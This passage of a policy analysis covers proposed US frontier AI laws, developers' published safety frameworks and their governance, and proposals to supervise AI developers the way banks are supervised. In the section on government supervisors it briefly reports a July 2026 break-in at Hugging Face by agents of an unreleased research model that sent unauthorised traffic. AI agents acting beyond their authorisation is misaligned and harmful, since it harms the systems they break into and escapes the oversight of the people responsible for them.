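The two sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. Its preemption clause has no three-year limit, but it covers only transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets. The clause's wording is less clear. It bars states from enforcing laws that impose "new" obligations, and California could argue that its existing obligations are not new.

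A state law requiring an independent risk executive might survive, because it would arguably regulate internal structure and none of the three subjects, which are disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. California's anonymous channel might survive for the same reason. That would be useful, because the bill dropped the June draft's whistleblower protections. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises that omission.

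The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers by their revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months:

| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Yearly audit of compliance with the framework |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | The same audit, plus continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

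If the company in the example earned $2 billion in each year of the period, its total revenue is $6 billion, which is enough for the top tier. Its classification then depends on its spending. It is large if it spends $3 billion a year and very large if it spends $3.5 billion.

Under the federal proposal, a large developer would have to describe its internal governance, much as the states require, and undergo an audit modelled closely on Illinois's. Unlike the Illinois law, the proposal would give the auditor an explicit right of access to staff. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would set minimum requirements for every subject in the framework, including governance, and might use that power to demand more than a description. The federal government could seek court orders as well as fines of up to $1 million a day.

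As a very large developer, the company would also need a verifier's report at least every six months on whether its governance and safeguards were adequate. "Adequate" means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard would be hard to apply consistently, because the verifier would have to weigh, say, faster medical research against a small chance of a biological attack. The Illinois auditor has no comparable standard to apply.

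Congress had not passed the bill by late November, and its final form was unsettled. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of an updated version, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a separate bill that would override state laws, impose a duty of care on developers and let the government block unsafe models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed these terms from Reuters in September, before the senators had published any text.

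Three other House members want to let states go further than federal law. Their SAFE AI Act, so far only an outline, would require safety frameworks and incident reports and give the government emergency powers over dangerous models. Rep. Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat and one of the three, calls it "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

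The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, two days before the current Congress ends and any bill it has not passed lapses. The company therefore has to prepare for the state laws, whatever it expects the federal government to do.

### One national rule or several?

Obernolte and Trahan argue in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that AI's risks cross state lines and that only a bipartisan national law will outlast changes of government. They also warn of a patchwork of state rules in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by Obernolte's office. That concern applies less to frontier safety than to AI law in general. State legislatures introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, by Dunne's count, but the three frontier laws are nearly identical. To comply with all three, the company in the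 example needs one structure, one audit and three sets of filings.

Better arguments for a national rule concern federal capability and democratic legitimacy. The federal government has intelligence about foreign threats that a state emergency office lacks, and it can restrict a model nationwide. Dunne expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard everywhere, as global companies did with the EU's privacy law, so legislators in Illinois may end up setting rules for people in Utah who never voted for them.

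Supporters of state action reply that states can test ideas while Congress is deadlocked. CSIS describes the states as laboratories in which the most demanding proposals failed and more modest ones became law. The Illinois audit supports this view, since a version of it appeared in the federal bill within weeks of the governor's signature. A national rule that also barred states from going further would end these experiments, and Congress might be slow to update it.

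Timing is a more immediate objection. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) warned that preemption could remove state law before the federal government had developed the methods and assessors to replace it. The July text of the FRONTIER Act still had this problem. Its framework and audit duties would begin a year after enactment, and the government would have 180 days to set up incident reporting, but the preemption clause has no delayed start. For up to a year, California could not enforce its framework rules and no federal ones would apply.

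In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed but judged it harmful overall because it displaced so much state law. After the sponsors narrowed the preemption clause, he called the FRONTIER Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", though he still wanted some flaws fixed, according to Capitol Releases. Congress could close the gap in timing by letting each state duty lapse only when the matching federal duty begins.

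## How have AI developers responded to these requirements?

Developers have mostly responded by rewriting safety policies they had already published voluntarily. Anthropic and OpenAI have also written separate documents for regulators. The new texts explain at length which capabilities would make a model dangerous, but most are much less clear about who can stop a release and who checks the people who approve it.

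Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. By late 2025 twelve developers had one, including Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, found no public framework from the leading Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba in its 2025 comparison, *Indicator Risk Governance*. China's rules require companies to file documents with the government but not to publish a framework, so the absence of one does not suggest that these companies broke the law.

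### Five developers against a common standard

METR's template is a useful standard for judging developers' responses because METR wrote it for a hypothetical developer trying to satisfy both the EU Code and California's SB 53. Its chapter on responsibility covers the Code's four responsibilities (oversight, ownership, support and assurance), as well as resources, risk culture and readiness for serious incidents. A completed version should identify who manages the risk, who challenges the risk assessment and who would tell the board if the process failed. The standard is fairly modest, since METR does not consider the template state of the art or believe that it reduces risks to acceptable levels.

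The table applies it to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* read together with its *Preparedness Framework*, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* and xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026). "Stated" means the developer identifies a person or body, and "vague" means it mentions a function without identifying who performs it.

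| Developer and date | Who decides on release | Who monitors risk | Board or similar body | Assurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 8 July 2026 | Stated: chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Stated: the same officer; independence from research absent | Stated: board and Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the decision, and must approve it in one special case | Stated: outside review of procedures about once a year; outside review of risk reports in some cases |
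| OpenAI, 28 May 2026 and April 2025 | Stated: leadership, advised by a Safety Advisory Group | Vague: legal and compliance reviews | Stated: board's Safety and Security Committee; Irish subsidiary's board for the EU | Stated for security; vague for decisions about risk |
| Google DeepMind, 17 April 2026 | Vague: "appropriate governance function" | Vague: legal, compliance and safety reviews | Vague: "appropriate corporate governance bodies" | Vague: yearly assessment of adherence, assessor not identified |
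| Meta, 8 April 2026 | Stated: Chief AI Officer, though one passage also lets the Director of Alignment and Risk approve | Stated: the Director, who works under the Chief AI Officer | Stated: board oversees product and regulatory compliance | Stated: internal governance function reviews risk management periodically |
| xAI, 30 June 2026 | Vague: release only if risks are acceptable | Vague: unnamed "risk owners" | Absent in the August 2025 version | Absent in the August 2025 version |

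### Who can stop a release?

Anthropic's experts draft a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report and make the final decision on any development or release plans that depend on it. The officer also oversees how the company carries out its Responsible Scaling Policy, interprets the policy and receives reports of violations. Joint approval gives the officer more formal power than the EU Code's risk executive, who has no veto. But the officer also monitors decisions he or she helped make. The policy does not bar the officer from running research or explain what happens if the two approvers disagree.

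Anthropic's directors and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governance body, usually learn of the decision after it has been made. According to the Future of Life Institute, the version of the company's policy in force in 2025 sent such decisions to both bodies before the company went ahead. Under the current version, they must approve a report only if its argument relies heavily on marginal risk, meaning that Anthropic justifies going ahead partly because competitors' models already pose similar dangers. A board vote is sensible here because a company under competitive pressure will be tempted to make that argument. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, suggest requiring the board's consent for any model above a certain level of capability, which they think would have few drawbacks.

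At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice. The board's Safety and Security Committee can reverse leadership's decisions, which on paper is the strongest board power in the table. The newer document, which OpenAI wrote for regulators, adds little. It assigns legal responsibility to an American company and an Irish one, and makes the Irish company's directors responsible for overseeing systemic risk for EU purposes. This raises the same doubt as the platform rules do about how much influence the directors have.

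Meta has changed the most. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute could not tell who belonged to the "leadership team" that approved Meta's releases. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced a "more rigorous" framework, which names specific posts. The Director of Alignment and Risk runs the risk assessments and writes the reports. The Chief AI Officer must give the Director enough people, money and computing power, a requirement that closely follows the EU Code's rule on resources. Meta refused to sign the Code, but its framework now contains more of the Code's structure than the framework of xAI, which signed the safety chapter.

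Meta's release decisions still lack independence from its AI development. The Chief AI Officer leads that development and supervises the Director, so a Director who thinks a model is too dangerous has to persuade the executive responsible for building it. Meta describes its structure as a "Lines of Defense" model, and the internal governance function may provide some independent scrutiny, but the framework does not give that function a say in individual releases.

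The governance section of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is three sentences long. It claims that responsibilities are "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization", which is close to what the Code requires, but does not specify who is responsible for what. A GovAI researcher's review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the section thin because it does not explain who can block a deployment or what happens when teams disagree. The framework's February 2025 version, which predates the application of these laws, was more specific. It named an AGI Safety Council and two other internal councils that might review Google's plans for dangerous models.

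The governance section of xAI's framework opens with two sentences almost identical to a passage OpenAI published a month earlier. Both companies say they maintain "internal governance structures and practices designed to meet the requirements of applicable laws" and carry out "ongoing legal and compliance reviews". An official can learn very little about either company from wording that fits two such different companies equally well. xAI also makes its risk owners responsible for both reducing risks and monitoring incidents, two jobs that the Code is meant to keep separate.

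OpenAI describes its document as only a summary of its Safety and Security Framework, so the EU's AI Office may know more than the public does. But under California law, the same document is OpenAI's complete frontier AI framework. Google describes its governance in three sentences, which looks like an obvious test case for New York's rule that developers do so "in detail".

### Reports from employees

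Anthropic's policy on internal warnings is the most detailed. Employees can report violations anonymously and can choose a recipient other than the Responsible Scaling Officer. If a report is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a director. The board receives an update every quarter. Anthropic gives the unredacted risk report to at least 200 employees, who could therefore notice if the public version is misleading. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public.

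In April 2026 Meta was still developing its procedure for reporting violations of its framework, although California had required an anonymous channel since January. Meta already had a general whistleblower policy, which may have satisfied the law. Under the planned procedure, every report would go to the Chief AI Officer, the Director of Alignment and Risk, and the governance team. An employee might reasonably hesitate to report that the Chief AI Officer had ignored a test result. The listed recipients do not include the company's board, although California law requires developers to share such reports with their directors every quarter.

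### How much outside checking do they promise?

Anthropic commits to hiring an outside reviewer about once a year to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether its decisions were good. A separate outside review of a risk report would cover the company's reasoning, but it is required only in two cases. The first is when the Trust requests it. The second is when a model could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or dramatically accelerate AI progress, and the public report is also too heavily redacted for readers to judge its conclusions.

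The rules for choosing these reviewers are stricter than those in the Illinois audit law. The Trust must approve them, they may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with its staff, and they should not depend entirely on AI companies for their income. However, the review comes late, since the chief executive will ordinarily have approved the report already. Reviewers can receive it up to a week after the board does, and have 30 days to comment. Anthropic hopes to complete the outside review earlier in future.

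The other developers leave more to their own discretion. OpenAI "may" ask outside experts for advice on risks and safeguards, and Google DeepMind involves them "as needed". OpenAI does commission regular outside audits of its information security, and xAI relies on similar audits. These audits can show whether a company restricts access to its models, but not whether its risk assessors have any influence over a launch.

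OpenAI and xAI also refer to ISO/IEC 42001 and to the risk management framework of NIST, the American standards agency. California requires developers to explain how they use such standards. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares developers' policies with them. OpenAI describes its approach only as "informed by" these standards, and xAI promises to consider them in annual reviews. Neither commitment would require the company to create a post or change a reporting line.

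### Voluntary policies and legal documents

Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, to serve as its framework under the law. Its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. OpenAI made a similar division in May 2026, though it still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law (OpenAI, 2026). xAI kept a single document. The first version, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), is dated the day before SB 53 took effect and includes a declaration that it complies with the Act.

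Keeping two documents is understandable, since lawyers will want the binding one to be cautious. A second, voluntary policy lets the company promise more, but the company can also withdraw those promises more easily.

Anthropic did so within weeks. In announcing its compliance framework, it argued that the law would prevent companies from quietly abandoning their commitments. In February 2026 it removed from its voluntary policy the commitment to pause development if it could not make a model safe enough. It did this openly, and its main stated reason was that a company that paused alone would fall behind less careful competitors. Williams and Freund found this argument largely convincing. They also pointed out that the old commitment had an escape clause, and that it discouraged Anthropic from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, which could trigger a pause or expensive safeguards.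 Coglianese and Lazer's model predicts the same problem, because a company has a reason not to look for risks if it must act on the ones it finds.

Anthropic released four more versions of the policy between April and July. The board has to approve each change, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that a policy the company can rewrite at any time depends mainly on trust. California's ban on false statements still gives the public some protection. Anthropic could be liable for claiming to follow a procedure it had abandoned, though not merely for changing the procedure.

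### Scores

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports reviewers' grades for companies in six areas, one of which is governance. Anthropic received the highest overall grade and led in five areas. OpenAI led in risk assessment because it ran a broader set of tests and worked with a wider range of outside testers. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral received failing grades, and Mistral came last.

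These results do not suggest that signing the EU Code makes a company safer by itself. Mistral signed all of it and xAI signed the safety chapter, yet both received failing grades, while Meta refused to sign and improved. However, the sample is small, the Commission only began enforcing the underlying duties in August 2026, and the two best companies are also signatories. The grades also depend partly on openness. Anthropic leads partly because it is relatively transparent, and a secretive company with good internal controls could score badly.

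The Institute's 2025 comparison is more relevant to governance because it compares each framework with the Code's measures on decisions, challenge, audit, oversight and culture. It found that neither Meta's nor xAI's framework mentioned an audit function, and that Google's mentioned auditing only as an example of a possible safeguard. OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks required audits, but mainly of security. The comparison gives no overall score, which is probably wise, because an excellent whistleblower policy could then obscure the lack of anyone to challenge the head of research.

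### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI had treated the model as a high cybersecurity risk. The group argued that OpenAI's own framework therefore required extra safeguards, which the company had not applied.

OpenAI replied that the safeguards were unnecessary. In the model's safety report, the company interpreted the framework as requiring them only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods (Fortune, 2026). A spokesperson told Fortune that the model had been through the full testing and governance process. Indirect tests had not shown such autonomy, and internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. But OpenAI had acknowledged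 that it had no definitive way to assess long-range autonomy.

The dispute depends largely on what the framework meant before the release. If it required safeguards for every model with high cyber risk, OpenAI could remove that requirement only by changing the framework and publishing a justification, not by explaining it differently in a safety report. If OpenAI's interpretation was correct, the remaining question is whether weak tests were enough to rule out autonomy. The Safety Advisory Group's agreement shows that OpenAI followed its internal procedure, but a company's own advisers can't settle its legal obligations. The complaint is not a legal finding either, because only California's attorney general can seek a penalty.

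OpenAI's new framework would make a similar complaint harder to bring. It divides cyber capabilities into three tiers but commits the company only to "appropriate" safeguards, not a specific set for each tier. This gives OpenAI more flexibility when a model does not fit the categories, but leaves watchdogs with fewer specific commitments to check the company's conduct against.

### Life behind the documents

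Employees who leave can describe things that a framework or an organisation chart does not show. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team for controlling future superhuman AI, resigned in May 2024. He wrote on X that safety culture and processes had taken second place to products, and that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. Leike was describing his own team's experience, before any of the new laws applied, but the shortage he complained about is the kind that boards are now supposed to prevent under the EU Code.

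None of the five developers' frameworks shows how often a risk officer has objected to a release, whether the objection delayed it, or how often leadership has rejected its advisers' recommendations. An officer who never objects may work at a careful company or may have learned that objecting is pointless. Developers could publish yearly counts of objections and delays without revealing anything useful to a thief or a competitor. The counts would need explanation, since a company could inflate them with trivial objections, but they would give outsiders evidence about the decisions made as well as the roles of the people involved.

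## What would it mean to supervise AI developers as banks are supervised?

Banks receive continuing oversight, known as prudential supervision. A government that supervised AI developers this way would assign examiners to each large developer year-round. The examiners would have access to the developer's staff and records, and could delay a model or make the company change how it manages risk. No AI law in the EU or the United States provides for this yet, though New York put its RAISE Act office inside the state's financial regulator.

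### How examiners work inside a bank

Three federal agencies supervise American banks: the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). Their supervisors enforce rules and also look for unsafe practices that no statute or regulation mentions, as the former Federal Reserve governor Tarullo explains in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (2026). The largest banks have dedicated teams of examiners. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest banking groups. Examiners read internal reports, question staff from the board downwards and ask managers to justify particular decisions.

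Under a system known as CAMELS, examiners rate each bank from 1 (best) to 5 on its capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. The management rating covers how well the board and executives run the bank. A poor rating can stop a bank from expanding or buying a competitor. Banks are not allowed to publish their ratings, partly because a poor one could frighten depositors into withdrawing their money.

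If examiners found that a bank's traders kept exceeding their risk limits and that nobody had told the board, they would traditionally send the bank a "matter requiring attention" (MRA), which the Miami Herald describes as a confidential directive to fix a problem or face possible enforcement. If the bank does too little in response, the examiners' agency can issue a cease-and-desist order, fine the bank or remove the executives responsible. As a last resort, the FDIC can end the bank's deposit insurance, which few banks would survive.

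Bank regulators were slow to get powers short of closing a bank. The National Banking Act of 1863 let the OCC close a national bank that broke the law, but closure was often too drastic for a modest breach. If a bank was imprudent without breaking the law, examiners could only ask it to change. Congress added cease-and-desist orders and the power to remove officials in 1966, and fines in 1978. Tarullo's history matters for AI because a regulator that can only shut a company down will often do nothing.

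Bank supervisors can limit a bank's growth until it fixes poor governance. In 2018, after Wells Fargo employees had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing beyond its existing size until it improved its governance and controls. The restriction lasted until June 2025. None of the American AI laws contains anything similar. The closest equivalent would be to forbid a developer from training a larger model until its risk executive had enough staff and authority.

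### The governance rules that examiners enforce

Under a Federal Reserve regulation, 12 CFR 252.33, a bank holding company with at least $100 billion in assets must have a risk committee on its board. The committee must be independent of other board committees, meet at least quarterly and have an independent director as chair. At least one member must have experience managing risk at a large, complex financial firm. The company must also appoint a chief risk officer, who reports directly to both the committee and the chief executive. It must set the officer's pay in a way that allows an objective assessment of risk, so a bonus tied to sales would be hard to defend.

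The OCC's "heightened standards", in Appendix D to 12 CFR 30, are a detailed version of the three lines model. They divide a large bank into front line units (such as trading or lending), an independent risk management unit that sets risk limits, and internal audit.

No front line executive may oversee the independent risk management unit. The unit's head has unrestricted access to the board, and the board or its risk committee must approve that person's appointment, removal and pay. The unit must also tell the board about significant cases in which its assessment of a risk differs from the chief executive's.

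The EU Code of Practice has a similar division of work but lacks these protections. If a developer followed the OCC's rules, its directors would learn if the chief executive dismissed the risk team's warning about a model's hacking ability. Appendix D is also fairly flexible. When a bank falls short of the standards, the OCC can demand a plan for complying, and can issue an order if the bank doesn't submit or follow one.

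In December 2025, the OCC proposed raising the asset threshold for these standards from $50 billion to $700 billion (OCC, 2025). This would cut the number of covered banks from 38 to 8, according to KPMG's *OCC Heightened Standards* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *OCC Proposes to Raise Threshold for Applying Guidelines Establishing Heightened Standards* (2026) reports that most large banks could then choose a framework that suits them better.

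### How supervision changed in 2025 and 2026

American regulators have been weakening bank supervision while AI experts have proposed copying it. A joint rule by the OCC and the FDIC took effect on 2 November 2026, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026). The rule defines an "unsafe or unsound practice", the legal basis for many enforcement orders, as one that departs from accepted standards of prudence. The practice must also have already harmed the bank, or be likely to do material financial harm to the bank or the deposit insurance fund.

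The rule also limits MRAs. Under the proposal, which the final rule largely follows, examiners could issue one only if a practice was imprudent and reasonably likely to cause material financial harm, or if the bank had broken a banking law. Examiners can still comment on weak policies or procedures, but only in non-binding "observations". The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but adopted comparable standards through guidance (Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026)).

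Supporters complained that many MRAs concerned non-financial risks and that bank employees spent more and more time on examiners' demands. Opponents replied that weak policies can be an early sign of financial trouble. The OCC and FDIC rejected that argument in *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) as unproven and inconsistent with their experience. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat has since asked regulators to scrap the limits, partly because of growing risks from AI.

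An AI supervisor could not easily work under such a standard. Bank examiners can estimate financial harm from balance sheets, whereas an examiner at an AI developer would mostly see procedures, test results and internal disagreements. If the examiner had to show that a catastrophe was likely before making a binding demand, few weaknesses would justify one.

In June 2026 the agencies' coordinating council proposed reshaping the CAMELS ratings that examiners give banks. Campbell (2026), in *Ready or not, bank examination is changing for good*, describes the proposal as part of a sea change in supervision. Tarullo cites press reports that the Federal Reserve would cut its supervision staff by 30%.

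The agencies have also relaxed their guidance on the statistical models banks use, for example, to price loans. Guidance from 2011, known as SR 11-7, called for "effective challenge", meaning critical review by competent people independent of a model's developers. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced it in April. Under the new text on the Federal Reserve website, banks will not face supervisory criticism for ignoring the guidance. The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. A legislator therefore can't simply extend the banks' current model guidance to OpenAI.

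### Proposals for examining AI developers

Researchers suggested supervising AI developers before any current frontier law existed. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) discussed licences and a supervisory authority with powers to enforce safety standards. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommended that regulators start with broad principles, watch closely how developers apply them, and write more specific rules as they learn.

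#### Government supervisors

Peter Wills has developed the idea furthest, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*. He defines supervision as officials' power to obtain information without opening a formal investigation, combined with discretion over how to act on it. Under his proposal, the law would forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submitted to supervision.

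Supervisors would begin with regular reports from the developer on its activities, safety measures and test results. They could then request more documents, interview employees and sit in on internal meetings. At first they might only spread good practices from one company to another. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a release, require changes to a model or, in extreme cases, revoke the developer's licence. Wills sees this as a way to avoid rigid rules while many of the most serious risks are still speculative.

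Supervisors would also see models that the public does not. Most of the agents in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face were instances of an unreleased research model, as Narayan (2026) notes in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*. OpenAI's engineers had noticed some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. An examiner reading the incident log in May might have questioned the traffic, but might equally have missed the danger, as the engineers did.

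#### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing outside safety evaluators permanently inside frontier developers and cited bank supervision as a precedent. He promised the evaluators access similar to an internal risk team's and freedom to publish their findings with limited redactions. OpenAI committed to the same first step.

Julie Andersen Hill, a banking law expert at the University of Wyoming, objects that these evaluators could only investigate and report. Bank supervisors can order a bank to end an activity, limit its growth or change its management. If the AI company picks the evaluators, controls what they see and can ignore them, Hill thinks they will look much like an internal compliance department, which Anthropic could create without government help (凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), relaying CNBC). Her objection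 to the comparison with banks is fair, but the evaluators could still be useful. Freedom to publish would make them more independent than a compliance officer, and a critical report could lead a state attorney general to investigate.

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, would turn the evaluators into supervisors by adding independent funding and a power to stop certain actions. All participating developers would pay into a common fund, so that no company paid its own examiners. The team would take a concern to a named senior manager, then to the board and finally to an independent body, with a time limit at each step. Somebody who did not report to the chief executive could then halt any of three actions:

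- starting a training run above a set amount of computing power;
- releasing a model above a set level of capability;
- letting AI agents operate outside a closed test environment.

Bank-style supervision of AI developers could start with a contract instead of a law. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to the New York clearing house, which, before the United States had a central bank, examined its member banks and could expel them. But a developer could refuse to sign the contract, and a cautious developer that signed might lose business to one that refused. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that the arrangement would need legislation to last.

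#### An industry body

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, prefers a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry-funded body that regulates American brokers under the oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). He proposes in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that the new body's board include independent technical experts and open-source representatives. Developers would at first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release (Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026)). Participation would become a condition of releasing a model in the United States once the process had been shown to work.

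In July, the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop, for a body that would report to the SEC, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The plan followed complaints about improvised federal action. In June, export controls had led Anthropic to disable its best models temporarily, and OpenAI had made significant changes to a model at the government's request. Both companies called the government's moves excessive. Much like the OCC in 1863, the government had some drastic powers and few moderate ones.

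Amodei argued in July for a stronger public agency, modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, that could block releases from its first day (Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026)).

| Proposal | Who examines | What they examine | Power to stop the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wills | Government supervisors | The company and its models, including unreleased ones | Delay a release, require changes, revoke a licence |
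| Amodei, July 2026 | Federal agency | Models before release | Block a release |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Outside evaluators based at the company | The company and its models | None, but they can publish |
| Rosenbacke and colleagues | Outside team paid from a common fund | The company's decisions and models | Halt listed actions, first by contract |
| Hassabis | Industry-funded body under federal oversight | Models before release | None at first; later, participation is a condition of release |

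The Hassabis plan is modeled on financial regulation, but it resembles product testing more than supervision. FINRA examines how brokerage firms run themselves, whereas the proposed body would mainly test models for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. If a developer's head of research regularly overruled the risk team but its latest model passed the tests, the body could miss the problem, while Wills's supervisors would be more likely to notice it.

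Critics also disagree about whether industry should play such a large part. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, Steele (2026) accepts a narrow role for self-regulatory bodies but opposes letting them replace public oversight. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) prefers independent standards and audits to a regulator under White House control. The FRONTIER Act would compromise by having licensed private experts continuously assess the largest developers under government rules. A Fortune (2026) piece supporting the bill adds that independent verification could help insurers cover catastrophic AI risks, because they currently have no trusted outside assessment.

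### Where the analogy with banks fails

A bank's capital ratio compares the owners' money with the bank's assets, usually weighted by risk. In a simple case, a bank with $100 billion in assets and $8 billion in capital can lose $8 billion before its creditors lose anything. Examiners can therefore use the ratio to judge how far the bank is from trouble. AI developers have no equivalent figure. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* warns that tests become less useful as models improve, that published results often omit their uncertainty and that a certificate soon goes out of date when a system keeps changing. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, thinks it is practical in principle to require developers to test a model before using it to build its successor, but asks who would decide that the model was safe enough.

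Nobody can directly measure the chance that a bank will fail either, so the contrast is smaller than it looks. Tarullo treats capital and liquidity as substitutes for that measurement, and bank supervision began long before modern capital rules. But banks fail often enough for regulators to learn which substitutes work. AI catastrophes would, one hopes, be too rare for that, so supervisors would have to learn from near misses such as the July break-in.

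The lack of a measure also gives supervisors more discretion. In testimony to Congress, the banking lawyer Tahyar (2025) argued that examiners need to be more accountable now that they judge management and controls, which involves more discretion than their older quantitative work. Her argument applies even more strongly to AI. Tarullo adds that Congress has never specified how safe banks should be, although capital and liquidity rules now settle much of that question. An AI supervisor would have no such rules and would have to decide how much catastrophic risk the public should accept. Congress could reduce this problem by setting even a rough standard in law.

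Deposit insurance also gives the government a reason to examine banks and a strong threat, which is to withdraw the insurance. An insurance fund pays depositors when a bank fails, which may tempt the bank to take more risk. A catastrophe involving an AI model could likewise harm people who had no say in the developer's decisions, so the government has a similar reason to intervene. But it has no comparable benefit to withdraw from AI developers.

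Banks also need a charter, while American AI developers generally need no licence to train a model. Wills would require one above a computing threshold, but as Ball and Ramakrishnan point out, a model below such a threshold may still be very capable. Their test based on research spending might work better.

Perhaps the most important difference is that a failure at an AI developer could be harder to contain than a bank failure. The FDIC can close a bank on a Friday and often reopen its branches under new ownership on Monday. No regulator could recall a stolen model, since thieves could copy it. An AI supervisor would therefore need to act earlier than a bank supervisor, and with less evidence.

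Frontier AI developers would be easier to supervise than banks in one respect, because there are fewer of them. If the United States has only five to ten, as Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate, a team of 20 examiners for each would require at most 200 people.

### Does closer supervision make banks safer?

The best evidence on ordinary supervision comes from a 2020 Journal of Finance paper by Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser, which compared similar banks that received different amounts of attention. The Federal Reserve divides the country into districts, and records of examiners' hours showed that they spent more time on the largest banks in each district, even after allowing for the banks' size and complexity. The study could therefore compare a bank that was among the largest in its district with a similar bank elsewhere that was not. The banks with more supervision had safer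 loans and more stable results, and suffered less in downturns, but they did not grow more slowly or earn less.

In 1983 the supervisory office for savings banks in several southern states moved from Little Rock to Dallas, and most of its staff declined to go with it. John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche found in a 2021 article that savings banks in the district then grew faster and took more risk than others, and later failed at a much higher rate. This is further evidence that supervision itself reduces risk, and it also shows how quickly losing staff can affect the banks they supervise.

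Both findings concern familiar risks such as bad loans. They give some reason to expect AI examiners to catch neglected procedures and understaffed teams, but are weaker evidence that examiners could recognise a new kind of dangerous model.

Supervision can fail even when examiners find the problems, as it did at Silicon Valley Bank. Depositors withdrew $42 billion in one day in March 2023, and regulators closed the bank the next morning. According to the Federal Reserve's review, published that April, the bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks. It had also gone without a chief risk officer for much of 2022. When its models showed too much risk from rising interest rates, managers changed the models' assumptions instead of fully dealing with the risk. An AI developer could do much the same by redefining a test that its model had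 failed.

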